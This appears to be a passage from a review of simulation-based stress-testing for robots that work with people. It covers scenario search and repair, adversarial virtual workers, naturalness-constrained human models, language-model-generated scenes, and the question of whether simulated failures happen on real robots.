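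Xu and colleagues also found that such data goes out of date quickly. When they reran logged parking scenarios with the finished agent, at least 71 of the 132 recorded failures no longer occurred. A surrogate models one version of a robot, so developers would have to retrain it whenever they changed the robot's behaviour.

### Late guesses and awkward joints

In one failure from the packaging archives, the robot realises too late which package the person is heading for. The person has labelled package 1 and the robot has stamped package 3, so the robot still has to stamp packages 1 and 2. It should go to package 2, which is nearer, unless the person is heading there, in which case it should go to package 1. The robot estimates that the person is more likely to be heading for package 1 or 3, so it sets off for package 2. The person is going there too, and by the time the robot realises this,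 it has to travel all the way back to package 1.

By this account, the robot still treats package 1 as a possible destination for the person, even though the person has already labelled it. With equal odds on the three packages, the robot gives package 2 two-thirds of the weight. Ruling out package 1 would make the odds even.

In another scenario, the robot never gave a wrong package a probability above 0.3, but the team was still slow. The robot's straight path between two parts of the table brought the arm close to its joint limits or to hitting itself, so the robot had to replan. One measure was the highest probability given to a wrong goal, so the archive kept slow runs with correct guesses separate from slow runs with bad ones. It also contained a scenario in which the robot gave a wrong package a probability of 0.9 but the team lost little time.

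Bhatt and colleagues also reversed the objective to look for good arrangements. In one, the packages were far enough apart for the robot to tell where the person was going, but close enough that neither had far to travel, and the task took 38 seconds. In another, the packages were close together, so the robot often guessed wrong but could switch quickly, and the task took 31 seconds.

### Repairing impossible scenes

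*Scenario repair* makes the smallest change that turns an impossible scenario into a valid one. In the packaging task, a mixed-integer program finds this change by minimising the sum of the squared distances that the packages move. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some unknowns are numbers, here the packages' coordinates, and others are yes-or-no choices, such as whether a package belongs to a given part of the table or is on a given side of its neighbour. Discarding impossible scenarios instead of repairing them would waste much of the search's effort if most of its proposals were impossible.

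For example, suppose that each package is 10 cm wide and that its centre may lie between 0 and 40 cm along the table or between 60 and 100 cm. The search proposes three packages in a row, centred at 20, 26 and 47 cm. The repair minimises the sum of the squared distances that the packages move. The first two packages overlap by 4 cm. Moving each 2 cm adds 2² + 2² = 8 to the sum, while moving only one adds 4² = 16. The third lies in the gap between the permitted areas. Moving it to 40 cm adds 7² = 49, and moving it to 60 cm adds 13² = 169. The best repair therefore puts the packages at 18, 28 and 40 cm, with a sum of 57.

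Repair moves every package that lies beyond the edge of the table onto the edge, so the search can keep moving further out without producing new scenes. Bhatt and colleagues discourage this by subtracting a penalty for the amount of repair from the objective. When they left out the penalty, CMA-MAE did significantly worse, and none of the SAS or DSAS runs finished. The search had moved to extreme parameter values where the network's predictions were badly wrong, and the resulting numerical errors stopped the program.

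### Kitchens in the style of human designers

A repaired scene can be valid and still look unlike anything a person would build. *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by training a generative adversarial network to produce kitchens that resemble human-made ones. The training set contained 308 kitchens, made up of 77 levels recreated from the *Overcooked* games and their mirror images. One network learns to produce kitchens while another is trained to distinguish them from the human-made ones, and each improves against the other. After training, the first network turns any list of 32 numbers into a kitchen. The search varies those 32 numbers instead of the kitchen's 150 tiles, so the kitchens it finds stay close to the style of the originals.

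Most of the generated kitchens were still unusable, for example because they had no pot or a counter blocked the way to it. A mixed-integer program repaired them so that each had one robot, one person, one or two of each kind of equipment, and a clear path from the person to everything important. The program minimised a total penalty, with 1 added for each tile an object moved and 20 for each object deleted, so it usually shifted a misplaced pot instead of removing it. When Fontaine and colleagues repaired random tiles the same way, the kitchens worked but were cluttered and disorganised.

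The generative model provided the style and most of the variety. In one comparison, with 10,000 evaluations each, a CMA-ME search found 624 different kitchens and feeding random numbers to the model found 563. This advantage was modest but statistically significant over five runs of each. The kitchens that only the search found were often unusual, with narrow corridors leading to dead ends.

Fontaine and colleagues looked for failures by simulating each kitchen with two robots, one that always knew what the simulated person was about to do and one that had to infer it. The search objective, or score, was the difference between the two robots' results. A kitchen where everything is far apart slows both robots and scores low, so a high score points to a problem with inference.

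The simulated person's behavior partly caused two of the failures. In one kitchen, the person picks up an onion just as the robot fills the last pot. The person's program has no rule for this, so they walk to the pot and wait there, blocking the robot. In another, the two get stuck in a corridor, and a rule for freeing them makes the person take a random step back towards the onions. The robot infers that the person is going to get an onion and does not make way.

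Fontaine and colleagues then tested how much the results depended on the simulated person. They reran kitchens with a person who acted at random one step in ten, and compared the kitchens' rankings on each measure with the original rankings. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, fell from 0.66–0.92 to 0.39–0.76. A kitchen's place in the archive therefore only moderately predicts what would happen with a slightly different person.

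They also tested twelve of the kitchens online with 27 people aged 20 to 30, who controlled the human cook from a keyboard. In kitchens where the simulation had divided the work unevenly, real players and the robot also divided the onions and the deliveries less evenly. In kitchens chosen for good coordination, both cooks were active at the same time for more of the task. But the time spent stuck did not differ significantly. The deadlocks, which would matter most to a stress-tester, largely disappeared because people quickly gave way.

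A network trained to imitate game levels learns game designers' preferences, which may not match real kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) uses no generative model. Its generator takes the walls from standard *Overcooked* layouts and puts the essential objects in places known to be reachable, so no kitchen needs repair, but it has only five wall plans. The simulation runs 10 million steps per minute on one graphics processor, including training. The 2021 experiments took 12 to 18 hours on 120 processors. At the newer speed, running 50 trials of 100 steps in each of 10,000 kitchens would take about five minutes if the robot's planner were as fast as the neural networks in the 2025 study.

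### Workplaces built by coding agents

Language models that write and run code can now build far more detailed scenes. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026) describes agents that build simulated factory workplaces from a written task. An agent plans the steps of the work, then chooses objects from a catalogue and places them. Ordinary code checks the scene and rejects it if, for example, two objects overlap by more than 5 mm or something floats more than 1 cm above its support. Other language models then judge whether the scene suits the task. If a scene fails, the agent revises it using the measured errors. Unlike a mixed-integer program, this process doesn't guarantee the smallest change, or any valid result, but it can handle requirements that are hard to write as equations.

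The agent repairs far more objects when it is given the measured errors. Of 32 individual objects, such as racks and containers, 12 failed their first check. With the measurements, the agent fixed 11 of the 12 in one revision, compared with four when it started again from scratch and two when it was told only that the object had failed. In a separate test of simple layouts of boxes and shelves, six language models met the requirements in four of 54 trials on the first attempt and in 40 within five attempts.

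Complete workplaces are harder to generate. For ten industrial tasks, the number of accepted scenes ranged from none to seven, depending on the language model and the critic. One model had seven scenes accepted when it acted as its own critic and three in a new run with a different critic. The critics used catalogue descriptions rather than images, so they could miss a teapot used in place of a vise. Objects missing from the catalogue blocked many runs.

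In every search described so far, each run starts from a tidy scene and soon ends. A search over 100-second runs, for example, can't find a failure that takes an hour to develop. *HolidayFactory 1.0* also addresses this limit, with seven benchmark tasks that continue for many jobs without a reset, so a badly placed part stays where it is and can obstruct the next job. Even if jobs don't affect each other, a robot that succeeds at 95% of them will complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time.

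The system currently supplies test environments but does not search them for failures. None of the seven tasks includes a person. Holiday Robotics has not yet compared robot policies on the tasks, checked the physics against real hardware or measured how varied the generated scenes are. It mentions quality diversity search as one way to keep the scenes varied. Combining the system with this kind of search would be a natural next step, and detailed physics would make each simulation require enough computation to justify using a surrogate.

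### What still does not scale

The packaging experiment is more complex than the joystick task but much simpler than working in a kitchen. All three packages are the same type of object. The simulated person is described as noisily rational, but there is almost no noise in their choices. With the settings that Bhatt and colleagues used, a move that makes the route one grid square longer is roughly 20,000 times less likely than the best move. The person also never forgets a step or reacts to the robot, so the failures come almost entirely from where the packages are. Even when the search could vary the person's speed and rationality, it found broadly the same kinds of failure, probably because the permitted ranges excluded very slow or irrational people.

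More detailed scenes also need more parameters. The algorithms based on CMA-ES keep a table of how every parameter varies with every other. This table has 900 entries for 30 parameters and a million for 1,000. Nikolaidis reports that versions with a simplified table often perform almost as well with far less computation. The table in DSAS stays small because it covers only the three coefficients.

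Adding measures is harder, because the number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of measures. Bhatt and colleagues suggest fixing the number of cells and spreading them evenly over the space, but Hedayatian and Nikolaidis point out that each cell then gets larger as measures are added. If 10,000 cells share two measures, each cell spans about 1% of the range of each measure. With ten measures, it spans about 40%. One cell would then cover scenarios with bottles 5 cm apart and 17 cm apart, and would keep only the worse of the two. The smoother thresholds of Tjanaka and colleagues help a search keep moving through such a space, but their method still stores results in an archive of cells.

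Finally, a larger archive means more work for people. Bhatt and colleagues' software does not explain why the robot behaved as it did, so someone has to replay each failure and work out its cause.

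## Are the failures found plausible? Constraining simulated human behaviour

Anyone who replays a failure found by a search has to decide whether a real person would ever behave that way. If the algorithm can move the simulated person without limits, it will find failures in which the person throws an arm into the robot's path or turns away from the help they need. Keeping the person close to expected behaviour will mostly reproduce the sessions that went well in the laboratory, and the search may never simulate a forgetful cook.

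Researchers disagree about which of these mistakes is worse. Huck and colleagues based their 2020 search for factory hazards on adaptive stress testing, a method developed for aircraft and later used on self-driving cars. The original method gives the search a bonus for likely actions, but Huck and colleagues removed it because they wanted to find hazards "independently of their probability". He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, worry about the opposite mistake. They argue that a search for small harmful changes to a person's movement can give a misleading picture of a robot, because the robot might fail after a small, contrived change yet cope with a much larger change of a kind people really make.

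Each position suits its setting. Many factory hazards have a simple remedy, such as a wider sensor mat, which is worth having even if the accident is unlikely. Safety standards also require a hazard analysis to cover workers' errors as well as the intended workflow. The robots that He and colleagues study, by contrast, learn by training with a simulated person. Fixing one means retraining it, and practice with very strange partners may make it worse at helping ordinary ones.

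### A virtual worker who looks for trouble

In the 2020 study, an algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search steers the virtual worker. It simulates a sequence of eight actions, scores the result and updates its estimate for each action it took along the way. At a situation s that it has met before, it usually picks the action a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

and it sometimes tries a new action instead. Q(s,a) is the average score that followed action a in that situation, N(s) is the number of visits to the situation, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search tried a there. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. After 100 visits, an action with 25 tries gets a bonus of 2c and an action with four tries gets 5c.

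The score rises with the robot's speed and falls with its distance from the worker. At a given speed, the score is four times as high at half a metre as at 2 metres. Two versions of this search found the planted hazards in 28 and 29 of 30 runs, compared with 14 for random sequences.

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, extended the test to six workplaces. They added standing still to the worker's movements, which raised the number of combinations of walking and bending from 30 to 36, and gave the worker a jointed arm that could reach around barriers. A contact counted as unsafe only if its estimated force could exceed the limit that an industry specification sets for that part of the body. People outside the project designed the workplaces, each with one deliberate flaw. Each search ran ten times per workplace and tried up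 to 320 sequences per run. The table gives the average number of sequences tried, with the number of runs that missed the hazard in brackets.

| Flaw | Tree search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Feed opening too close to the robot | 16.3 (0) | 37.4 (0) |
| Sensor mat too narrow | 131.6 (1) | 203.4 (4) |
| Slowed robot can still injure the head | 83.1 (0) | 115.8 (1) |
| Light curtain stops the robot too late | 14.9 (0) | 28.5 (0) |
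| Scanner stops only one of two robots | 69.4 (0) | 174.3 (2) |
| Speed limit ignores a heavy load | 24.6 (0) | 71.1 (0) |

Random search needed 1.4 to 2.9 times as many sequences. The results varied so much between runs that the difference for the head injury could easily be due to chance, but overall, random search clearly needed more sequences.

This worker has only physical limits, such as walking speed and joint range. The score does not depend on whether a worker would have a reason to make the movement. Some of the hazards are still plausible. In one, the worker reaches the robot behind the narrow mat by walking around the mat and putting an arm behind the fence, as someone might to pick up a dropped part. But eight random-looking turns and bends could end in the same collision, and the search does not distinguish between the two sequences.

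The force estimate is also deliberately cautious. It uses the robot's speed but not its direction, so touching a robot arm that is moving away can count as a dangerous collision. Huck and colleagues therefore have a person replay each sequence and make the final judgement about whether the hazard is realistic. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, explains that this judgement is hard to automate because safety testing often has no universal hard rules and the answer depends on the context.

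### Mistakes in a known job

A factory worker usually has a set job, so a tester can describe mistakes as departures from it. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, simulated a worker who brings parts to a robot arm while a small vehicle carries the finished ones away. The worker has four actions: walk to the other station, pick up a part, wait, and put the part down. The intended order is walk, pick up, wait, walk, put down, wait. Three numbers describe how the worker carries this out: the walking speed and the two coordinates where the part lands on the table.

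Six steps with four choices each give 4,096 sequences. A table of permitted transitions removes those that cannot happen, such as putting down a part that the worker isn't holding, and leaves 266. Huck and colleagues call this a "rationality check", but it only tests whether a sequence is possible, so a worker who walks back and forth six times without touching a part would pass.

They rank the remaining sequences by the smallest number of basic errors needed to turn the intended sequence into each one. The basic errors are adding, omitting or replacing a step, and swapping two neighbouring steps. For example, waiting before putting the part down, instead of afterwards, counts as one error. They reason that most real mistakes lie close to the intended sequence, so a search with limited time should start there.

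The search also needs a measure of danger. It calculates the risk r at every moment and keeps the highest value:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the robot is slower than a critical speed,} \\ e^{-d} & \text{if it is faster and } d > 0, \\ F/F_{\max} + 1 & \text{if it is faster and touches the worker.} \end{cases}$$

Here d is the distance between the worker and the robot, F is the estimated collision force and F_max is the force limit for the body part involved. A typical critical speed is 250 mm per second. A fast robot half a metre away has a risk of 0.61, while one that hits the worker at 80% of the force limit has a risk of 1.8. In this example, a risk above 1.7 counted as hazardous.

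The search has two stages. The first uses 60% of the simulations to try different sequences, all with normal walking speed and placement, starting with those closest to the intended one. The second uses the rest on the riskiest sequences that aren't yet over the threshold, adjusting the walking speed and placement to raise the risk further. The baseline randomly picks a sequence from the same 266, along with a speed and placement.

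With 500 simulations, the search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences and the random baseline found 26.7. With 300 simulations, the averages were 16.9 and 17.2. The smaller budget is the more interesting test of plausibility, because with 500 simulations the first stage's 60% share was enough to run all 266 sequences, so their order made no difference. With 300, the first stage could run only 180 sequences and left out those furthest from the intended job. The search still found about as many hazards as the baseline, and they averaged 2.6 errors instead of 3.0. Putting likely mistakes first therefore brought the hazards modestly closer to the intended job here, with almost no reduction in the number found. A variant that chose sequences at random, in proportion to their risk, found fewer hazards than the baseline at both budgets.

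An average of 2.6 errors in a six-step job may be less far-fetched than it sounds, because one lapse by the worker can produce several errors in the sequence. For example, a worker might forget to pick up the part, wait for the vehicle, walk back to the robot, notice the mistake, and return to fetch the part. The resulting sequence of walk, wait, walk, walk, pick up, walk differs from the intended one by at least three basic errors, although the worker forgot only one thing. A ranking by the number of lapses would put this sequence near the top, but someone would have to describe how workers recover from each lapse.

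The method would suit the cook and the pot fairly well. Forgetting to empty the water is a single omission, so the search would reach it early, provided that the tester had listed emptying the pot as a step. But many household tasks have no fixed order, and "distance from the intended sequence" would be much less informative if many orders were acceptable. The worker model also leaves out changes in the walking path, so it can't represent someone who takes a shortcut past the robot.

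### Learning what natural movement looks like

It is much harder to write rules for how someone holds out an arm than for the order of steps in a job. He and colleagues use a learned measure of *naturalness* instead, meaning how closely a simulated person's motion resembles reference human motion. Their method, RIGID, trains a neural network to control the simulated person. The network maximises

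$$-R(\pi_R, \pi') - \lambda\, D(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_H),$$

where π_R is the robot policy under test, π′ is the new simulated person and π_H is the reference person. R is the reward that the robot and the person earn together, so −R is high when the robot does badly. D is the divergence between the new person's motion and the reference, and λ sets how much that divergence counts.

D is hard to calculate for two neural networks, so RIGID estimates it with another network, called a discriminator. The discriminator learns to score reference motion −1 and the new person's motion +1. It trains against the network that generates the new person's motion, like the pair of networks used to generate kitchens in the previous section.

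To illustrate the effect of λ with invented numbers, suppose the robot loses 10 points when the person flails (divergence 4), 6 points when the person draws an arm slowly across the body (divergence 1), and 1 point when the person follows the reference motion (divergence 0). With λ = 1, the three motions score 6, 5 and 1, so the search selects flailing. With λ = 2, they score 2, 4 and 1, so it selects the slow movement. With λ = 6, they score −14, 0 and 1, so it selects the reference motion, which is useless as a stress test.

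He and colleagues see no principled way to choose one value of λ, so they try many. For each robot, they train 54 simulated people with values between 0.00001 and 10, adding more values where naturalness changes abruptly. This takes 648 processor-core hours. They then plot each simulated person's naturalness (the share of the motion that the discriminator classifies as reference motion) on the horizontal axis and the harm to the robot's performance, scaled from 0 to 1, on the vertical axis. The outermost points form the *natural-adversarial frontier*. For each point on it, the search found no simulated person who was at least as natural and did more harm.

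The area under this curve summarises the robot's robustness, and a smaller area is better. However, robots with the same area can behave very differently. A robot that fails completely with everyone whose naturalness is below 0.5 and never with anyone above it has an area of 0.5. So does a robot that works at half its full performance with everybody, including people who move exactly like the reference. Most users would probably prefer the first robot, so He and colleagues recommend looking at the whole curve.

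### Scratching an itch in virtual reality

The test of RIGID used a simulated robot arm that scratches an itch for a seated person. The itch is in the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm, and only the person knows which. The robot has 100 time steps, or about 15 seconds, and succeeds if it keeps meaningful contact with the right place for 25 of them. It loses reward for touching the person anywhere else. After training, the robots succeeded almost every time with the simulated person they had trained with. RIGID still found many failures with a naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8. In some failures, the robot hit the person's head.

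To test whether real people could produce anything worse than the search had, He and colleagues put eight novices in a virtual-reality version of the task. The novices watched three successful runs and then made similar movements in their own way. One of the researchers, acting as an expert, also tried to make the robot collide. For both robots tested, every point from the novices and the expert lay below the RIGID frontier, meaning that the search had found something more harmful at the same naturalness. The expert also reported that the robot with the larger area was easier to make fail, simply by extending an arm.

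This is good evidence that the search beats a person at finding failures by hand, but much weaker evidence that the frontier encloses every natural failure. If none of eight randomly chosen people goes beyond the frontier, as many as 31% of the population could still do so. The novices were also told to move like the reference, which would have discouraged unusual movement.

Another 15 novices took part in a test of whether the discriminator's naturalness scores matched human judgement. They saw a reference run beside two snapshots, one from RIGID and one from a virtual-reality user whose motion had a similar naturalness score, and chose the snapshot closer to the reference. They had no strong preference for either. But a snapshot can't show whether a movement was jerky or strangely timed, and the novices were asked about resemblance to the reference, not whether a person would move like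 that.

The difference matters because the reference came from a simulated person, not a human. It consisted of 40 runs, about ten minutes of motion, by a simulated person that had learned to scratch its itch together with a simulated robot. "Natural" therefore meant close to the way one trained program moved. If that program held its arm oddly, the discriminator would treat the odd position as normal.

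He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is "only as good as the synthetic human models", but say the method can use recordings of real people without changing the algorithm. They also argue that assistive tasks usually have a standard form. Someone being dressed has to extend an arm, for instance, so it makes sense to measure variation around that movement.

Recordings would solve the problem of the artificial reference, but the tester would still have to decide whose movements to record. A discriminator trained on people with steady arms would give a person with a tremor a low score, even though that person may be more likely to need the robot. Naturalness measures how typical a movement is of the reference group, so the tester would need recordings from each group of intended users, and ten minutes in total would provide little data for each.

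The discriminator also has no memory, so a person who jumps between ordinary poses, or freezes in one, can look natural. For new tasks, He and colleagues suggest building the measure from features such as the robot's poses, speeds and contact forces. If those features describe the robot, a wild swing of its arm could make a run look unnatural even though the person did nothing odd. When they replaced the discriminator with a statistical measure of distance, the search found fewer harmful movements in some regions but also some new ones. They suggest combining several measures, which seems sensible because one measure may exclude a failure that another would allow.

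He and colleagues also trained a robot on the failures. They hand-picked the most harmful simulated people with a naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8, then continued training the robot, using these people in 15% of the runs. For comparison, they trained one robot with several simulated people and another with PALM, an earlier method that learns to recognise different kinds of behaviour.

| Training | Area under the frontier | Success rate |
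|---|---|---|
| One simulated person | 0.630 | 100% |
| Several simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| One simulated person, then RIGID failures | 0.473 | 100% |

Training on the failures reduced the area by a quarter without lowering the success rate. Training with several people reduced the area less and lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points, which supports the concern that practice with varied partners can make a robot worse at ordinary help. PALM's area was larger than the original robot's, although the accompanying text describes both existing methods as improvements. The comparison favours RIGID somewhat, because the same kind of search was used to find the training examples and to calculate the final score. The success rates were also measured with simulated people.

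### Asking a language model what people do

Constraining simulated people with rules requires knowing what job they are doing, and using a discriminator requires reference motion. Large language models are trained on many descriptions of what people do in warehouses, kitchens and hospitals, so several groups now use them to propose behaviour. Wu, Lu and colleagues developed one such method, RVSG, with the Spanish robot maker PAL Robotics (*Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, 2025). They used it with GPT-4.1 to test the company's wheeled warehouse robot in simulation.

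GPT-4.1 receives a labelled map of the warehouse, the robot's route and a requirement for the robot, such as keeping a safe distance. It describes a realistic scene that could lead the robot to violate the requirement, gives two simulated people tasks in that scene, turns the tasks into points on the map, and checks the result for errors. A separate program, HuNavSim, moves the people between those points. It simulates their movement as if forces pushed them away from each other and from obstacles, and it has rules for how individuals react to the robot. After each run, GPT-4.1 receives the results and revises the people's tasks and paths, up to four times per scene. It also receives a record of earlier scenes so that it can propose different ones.

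Wu and colleagues compared this system with a version that lacked the feedback and the record. On five routes, adding them reduced the average distance between the robot and the nearest object from 1.95–3.72 metres to 0.39–1.50 metres. Collisions with people rose from 0.7 to 8.0 per scene on one route but only from 1.2 to 1.3 on another. When the aim was to delay the robot, the guided scenes added 0.4 to 2.0 seconds to trips of 20 to 31 seconds, a delay that a warehouse manager might not notice.

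Guidance made the written descriptions more varied in all 15 combinations of route and requirement, but it made the movements of the robot and the people more varied in only seven. For collisions, it made the movements less varied on every route. Different descriptions had led to similar encounters. Wu and colleagues add that guidance reduced coverage of rare, potentially critical cases, some of which the unguided version had found. A search run by a language model can still concentrate on a few effective ways to cause failures.

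The evidence that these simulated people behave realistically is thin. Wu and colleagues cite the model's common sense, HuNavSim's design and their own checks of some of the output, but they neither asked warehouse workers to rate the scenes nor compared the scenes with recordings. The feedback is another reason for caution, because when the model revises a scene, it changes the tasks and paths but not the description. A description of a worker carrying boxes to a packing table may sound ordinary while the revised path repeatedly takes the worker in front of the robot. Wu and colleagues' industrial partners still recommend that an expert check the scenes, so the method saves work but does not replace human judgment.

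*GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar models to robots that touch people. Given a request such as scratching someone's right forearm, AI agents choose a body and a pose, place the person on furniture, position the robot and write its motion. Other agents examine images of each stage and reject errors such as limbs that bend the wrong way or a pose that doesn't suit the task. A coordinating agent can return to an earlier stage when a later one fails. The system generated 50 care scenarios without manual help, with an average of 16 rounds of criticism each. The agents rejected at least one proposed pose in 22 of the scenarios and at least one placement of the person in 40.

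A failure search could use GenPHRI as a source of simulated people and rooms, though GenPHRI does not search for failures itself. At present it supports only sitting and lying, and the simulated person stays still while the robot trains. Twelve participants aged 18 to 35 tried the resulting bathing and scratching robots and watched videos of the simulations. On a scale from one to seven, they rated how closely each interaction followed the written request. The median ratings were between 5.5 and 6.5 for the simulations. For the physical robots using a trained policy, they were 5.0 for bathing and 4.25 for scratching. These ratings show that the system did roughly what the request described, but not that a frail patient would sit or lie in the generated pose.

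Wang and colleagues moved the simulated person's arm by 2 to 3 cm partway through the scratching task, and the robot still reached 92% of its targets, the same as without movement. When real participants moved their arms by an amount they chose themselves, completion fell from 79% to 63%. The simulation and the physical trial scored contact differently, so only the effect of movement can be compared, not the absolute figures. The simulated movement was evidently too small or too simple to expose the weakness that appeared with real participants.

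*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for robots that work with people, simulates more active people. A language model writes the interaction, and another model turns descriptions of movement into motion. The simulated people may point, hand over objects or interfere with the robot's work. The best robot policy succeeded in 53% of tasks where the person gave instructions and 50% where the person and robot worked together, but every policy succeeded in only 10% when the person interfered.

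Only 786 of the 2,000 generated runs passed the automatic checks and a manual inspection. Some checks remove errors such as a hand passing through an object. Others are riskier for stress-testing, such as the one that rejects runs in which the steps don't follow the script. With that check, a person who accidentally does things in the wrong order will appear only if the script calls for the mistake. Liu and colleagues state that their simulated people cannot fully capture the variability and ambiguity of real behaviour.

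A more direct test of realism would replay the behaviour of real and generated workers on the same animated figure and ask experienced colleagues to tell them apart. Even if they could not, the generator might never produce the unusual behaviour that causes accidents. To check that, testers could collect descriptions of near misses from a workplace, withhold them from the model, and count how many of those near misses it generates unprompted. The same test would work for the virtual worker and for RIGID, so all three approaches could be compared.

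### Distraction, fatigue and habit

Much of what makes people unpredictable develops over longer periods than these simulations cover. The virtual worker in the six workplaces acts for 1.6 seconds, the person with the itch for 15 seconds, and the people in the warehouse for about half a minute. Every run starts afresh, so the simulated people are never tired from hours of work or annoyed by earlier failures.

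Testers can represent some effects of tiredness and distraction in the starting conditions. In the parts-delivery job, a tired worker could walk more slowly and place parts less accurately, and the search already varies both. A distracted worker could leave out a step. But distraction also affects reactions. Someone reading a message may not notice that the robot has started to move, and may make several mistakes in a row before looking up. A list of separate errors doesn't capture their shared cause. A language model can easily describe a worker who is looking at a phone, but the description has no effect on safety in the simulation unless the program that moves the simulated worker also delays the worker's reactions.

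Habits are harder to represent because the robot helps to create them. A worker who has watched a robot stop in time every day for months may begin to step closer, or to reach past it without waiting. This would count as an error under the intended workflow, and a discriminator trained on people's first week with the robot would classify it as unnatural, though by then everyone on the shift might behave this way. Testers could record people again after some months, update the human model and repeat the search. But developers may decide against recording daily life around the robot, as Akinrintoyo and Salomons did to protect the privacy of people with dementia in their homes.

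## Do simulated failures occur with real robots and real people?

An accident in simulation might never happen in reality, even if the simulated cook behaves believably. The real arm might be a little stronger than the simulated one, or a real cook might see it lifting the full pot and shout.

A failure found in simulation would happen in reality only if the real robot also fails when a person acts the same way, and some people do act that way. The evidence for these two claims comes from different experiments. Developers also use simulators to choose between robots, which requires ranking the robots correctly but not getting their failure rates right. For example, if two robots fail in 40% and 20% of simulated scenarios but 4% and 2% of the time in homes, the simulated rates are ten times too high but still show which robot is better.

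### Re-enacting failures on a real arm

Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed time-outs from their joystick archives to check that the assistance algorithm, not the simulator, had caused them. They then reproduced some of the scenarios with a real robot arm and a person at the joystick, and the failures occurred again.

The joystick task is a fairly clean test because the robot receives only velocity commands from the person, and a program can send the same commands. Simulation and reality can differ more in the packaging task, where the robot has to track the person's hand. Bhatt and colleagues picked four scenarios from their archives and recreated them with a real robot arm. A user copied the simulated person's movements while a depth camera tracked the hand. In one scenario, the robot infers too late where the person is heading. In another, the arm comes close to its joint limits and has to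 replan.

These re-enactments show that the real robot fails if someone acts this way in this layout, but not that anyone would act this way, and Bhatt and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

The gap matters more for some failures than for others. The positions of the packages and the robot's straight-line path cause the delay near the joint limits, so it can happen when the person behaves normally. The failure with one bottle behind another requires a user who keeps pushing gently, which users in the pilot trials tended not to do, so it is much less likely than the delay to happen in normal use.

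Four re-enactments are also too few to show how many of the thousands of other archived scenarios would fail in reality. Even if the researchers had drawn the four at random and all had failed as predicted, up to 53% of the archived failures could still be artefacts of the simulator, at 95% confidence. If 29 random scenarios all failed as predicted, that bound would drop below 10%. Packaging runs last at most 100 seconds, so 29 of them would take less than an hour of robot time, plus the work of arranging the packages.

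Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest testing the other claim by recreating the object layout from a failure scenario, letting participants use the robot as they like, and seeing whether anyone produces the actions that cause the failure. This needs far fewer people than waiting for the failure in ordinary use. Suppose that one table in 50 has the troublesome layout and one user in 20 has the troublesome habit. The two would coincide in about one trial in 1,000, so a study with random tables would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If every participant gets the troublesome layout, 59 people are enough for the same chance. The search has already found that layout, which is perhaps the best argument for running it before a user study. The method is better suited to a robot that is slow or does not yield to the user than to one that might hurt someone.

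### Failures that belong to the simulator

Some of the failures that Bhatt and colleagues found during development came from bugs in their own software. For example, because of small errors in the file that describes the robot's parts and joints to the simulator, the simulated arm couldn't reach some places on the table that the real arm could. The search returned packages in those places as failures, and the team corrected the file.

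They rightly count this as an unexpected benefit, since the bugs might otherwise have distorted every later result. But it also shows why an archive of failures needs more checking than a random sample. Suppose a bug affects one random scenario in 1,000. A random batch of 10,000 will contain about ten such scenarios, which hardly change the average. A search, however, gives the first one it finds a very high score and then tries variations on it, so the bug can end up in many cells of the archive. A false time-out can also keep a genuine one out of its cell.

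An error in the other direction would be harder to notice. If the file had made the simulated arm's reach too long, the robot would have succeeded in simulation with packages that the real arm can't reach. Because the search looks for failures, it would not have targeted those scenarios, and re-enacting the archived failures would not have revealed the mistake. Testers would have to re-enact some successes too to catch it.

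### Real people with a simulated robot

Unlike re-enactment, which combines a real robot with a scripted person, virtual reality combines a simulated robot with a real person who can move freely. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) used it to test two robots at four tasks: feeding someone, giving them a drink, scratching an itch on their arm and washing their arm. One robot was a PR2, which the simulation could place wherever it worked best near the person, and the other was a Jaco arm with a fixed mounting. Each robot had a separate neural network for each task, trained on 50,000 simulated sessions of 20 seconds. The simulated man or woman in these sessions was of average build and held one pose throughout.

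Eight able-bodied people aged 19 to 24 then put on headsets and took the place of the simulated person. The software moved a virtual body to match each participant's head and hand movements. Erickson and colleagues told participants what the task was but not how to cooperate with the robot. Both conditions used virtual robots and the same physics, so most of the difference in results comes from replacing the simulated person with real people.

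| Task | PR2, simulated people | PR2, real people | Jaco, simulated people | Jaco, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 77% | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| Drinking | 59% | 75% | 32% | 0% |
| Scratching | 35% | 25% | 48% | 0% |
| Bathing | 13% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Average success | 46% | 50% | 46% | 16% |

The two robots looked equally good in simulation. With real people, the PR2 kept roughly the same average, while the Jaco's fell to about a third. Some of the individual gaps could be luck, because each figure for real people comes from only eight trials. A robot with a 13% success rate would fail all eight about one time in three, so the PR2's bathing result is weak evidence of a real gap. The Jaco's scratching result is harder to attribute to luck, because a robot with a 48% success rate would fail all eight only about one time in 190.

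The robots missed by a wide margin. The PR2 moved away from a participant it was supposed to wash, and the Jaco put its arm behind the wheelchair instead of scratching the itch. Erickson and colleagues traced these failures mainly to the simulated bodies, which had one fixed torso height for men and another for women, and never bent at the waist.

They had expected a motionless simulated person to be enough, because the networks have no memory of how the person moved. That reasoning overlooks the new poses that movement produces. Someone who moves freely will sometimes lean, and a network trained only on upright bodies may respond to a leaning one in almost any way.

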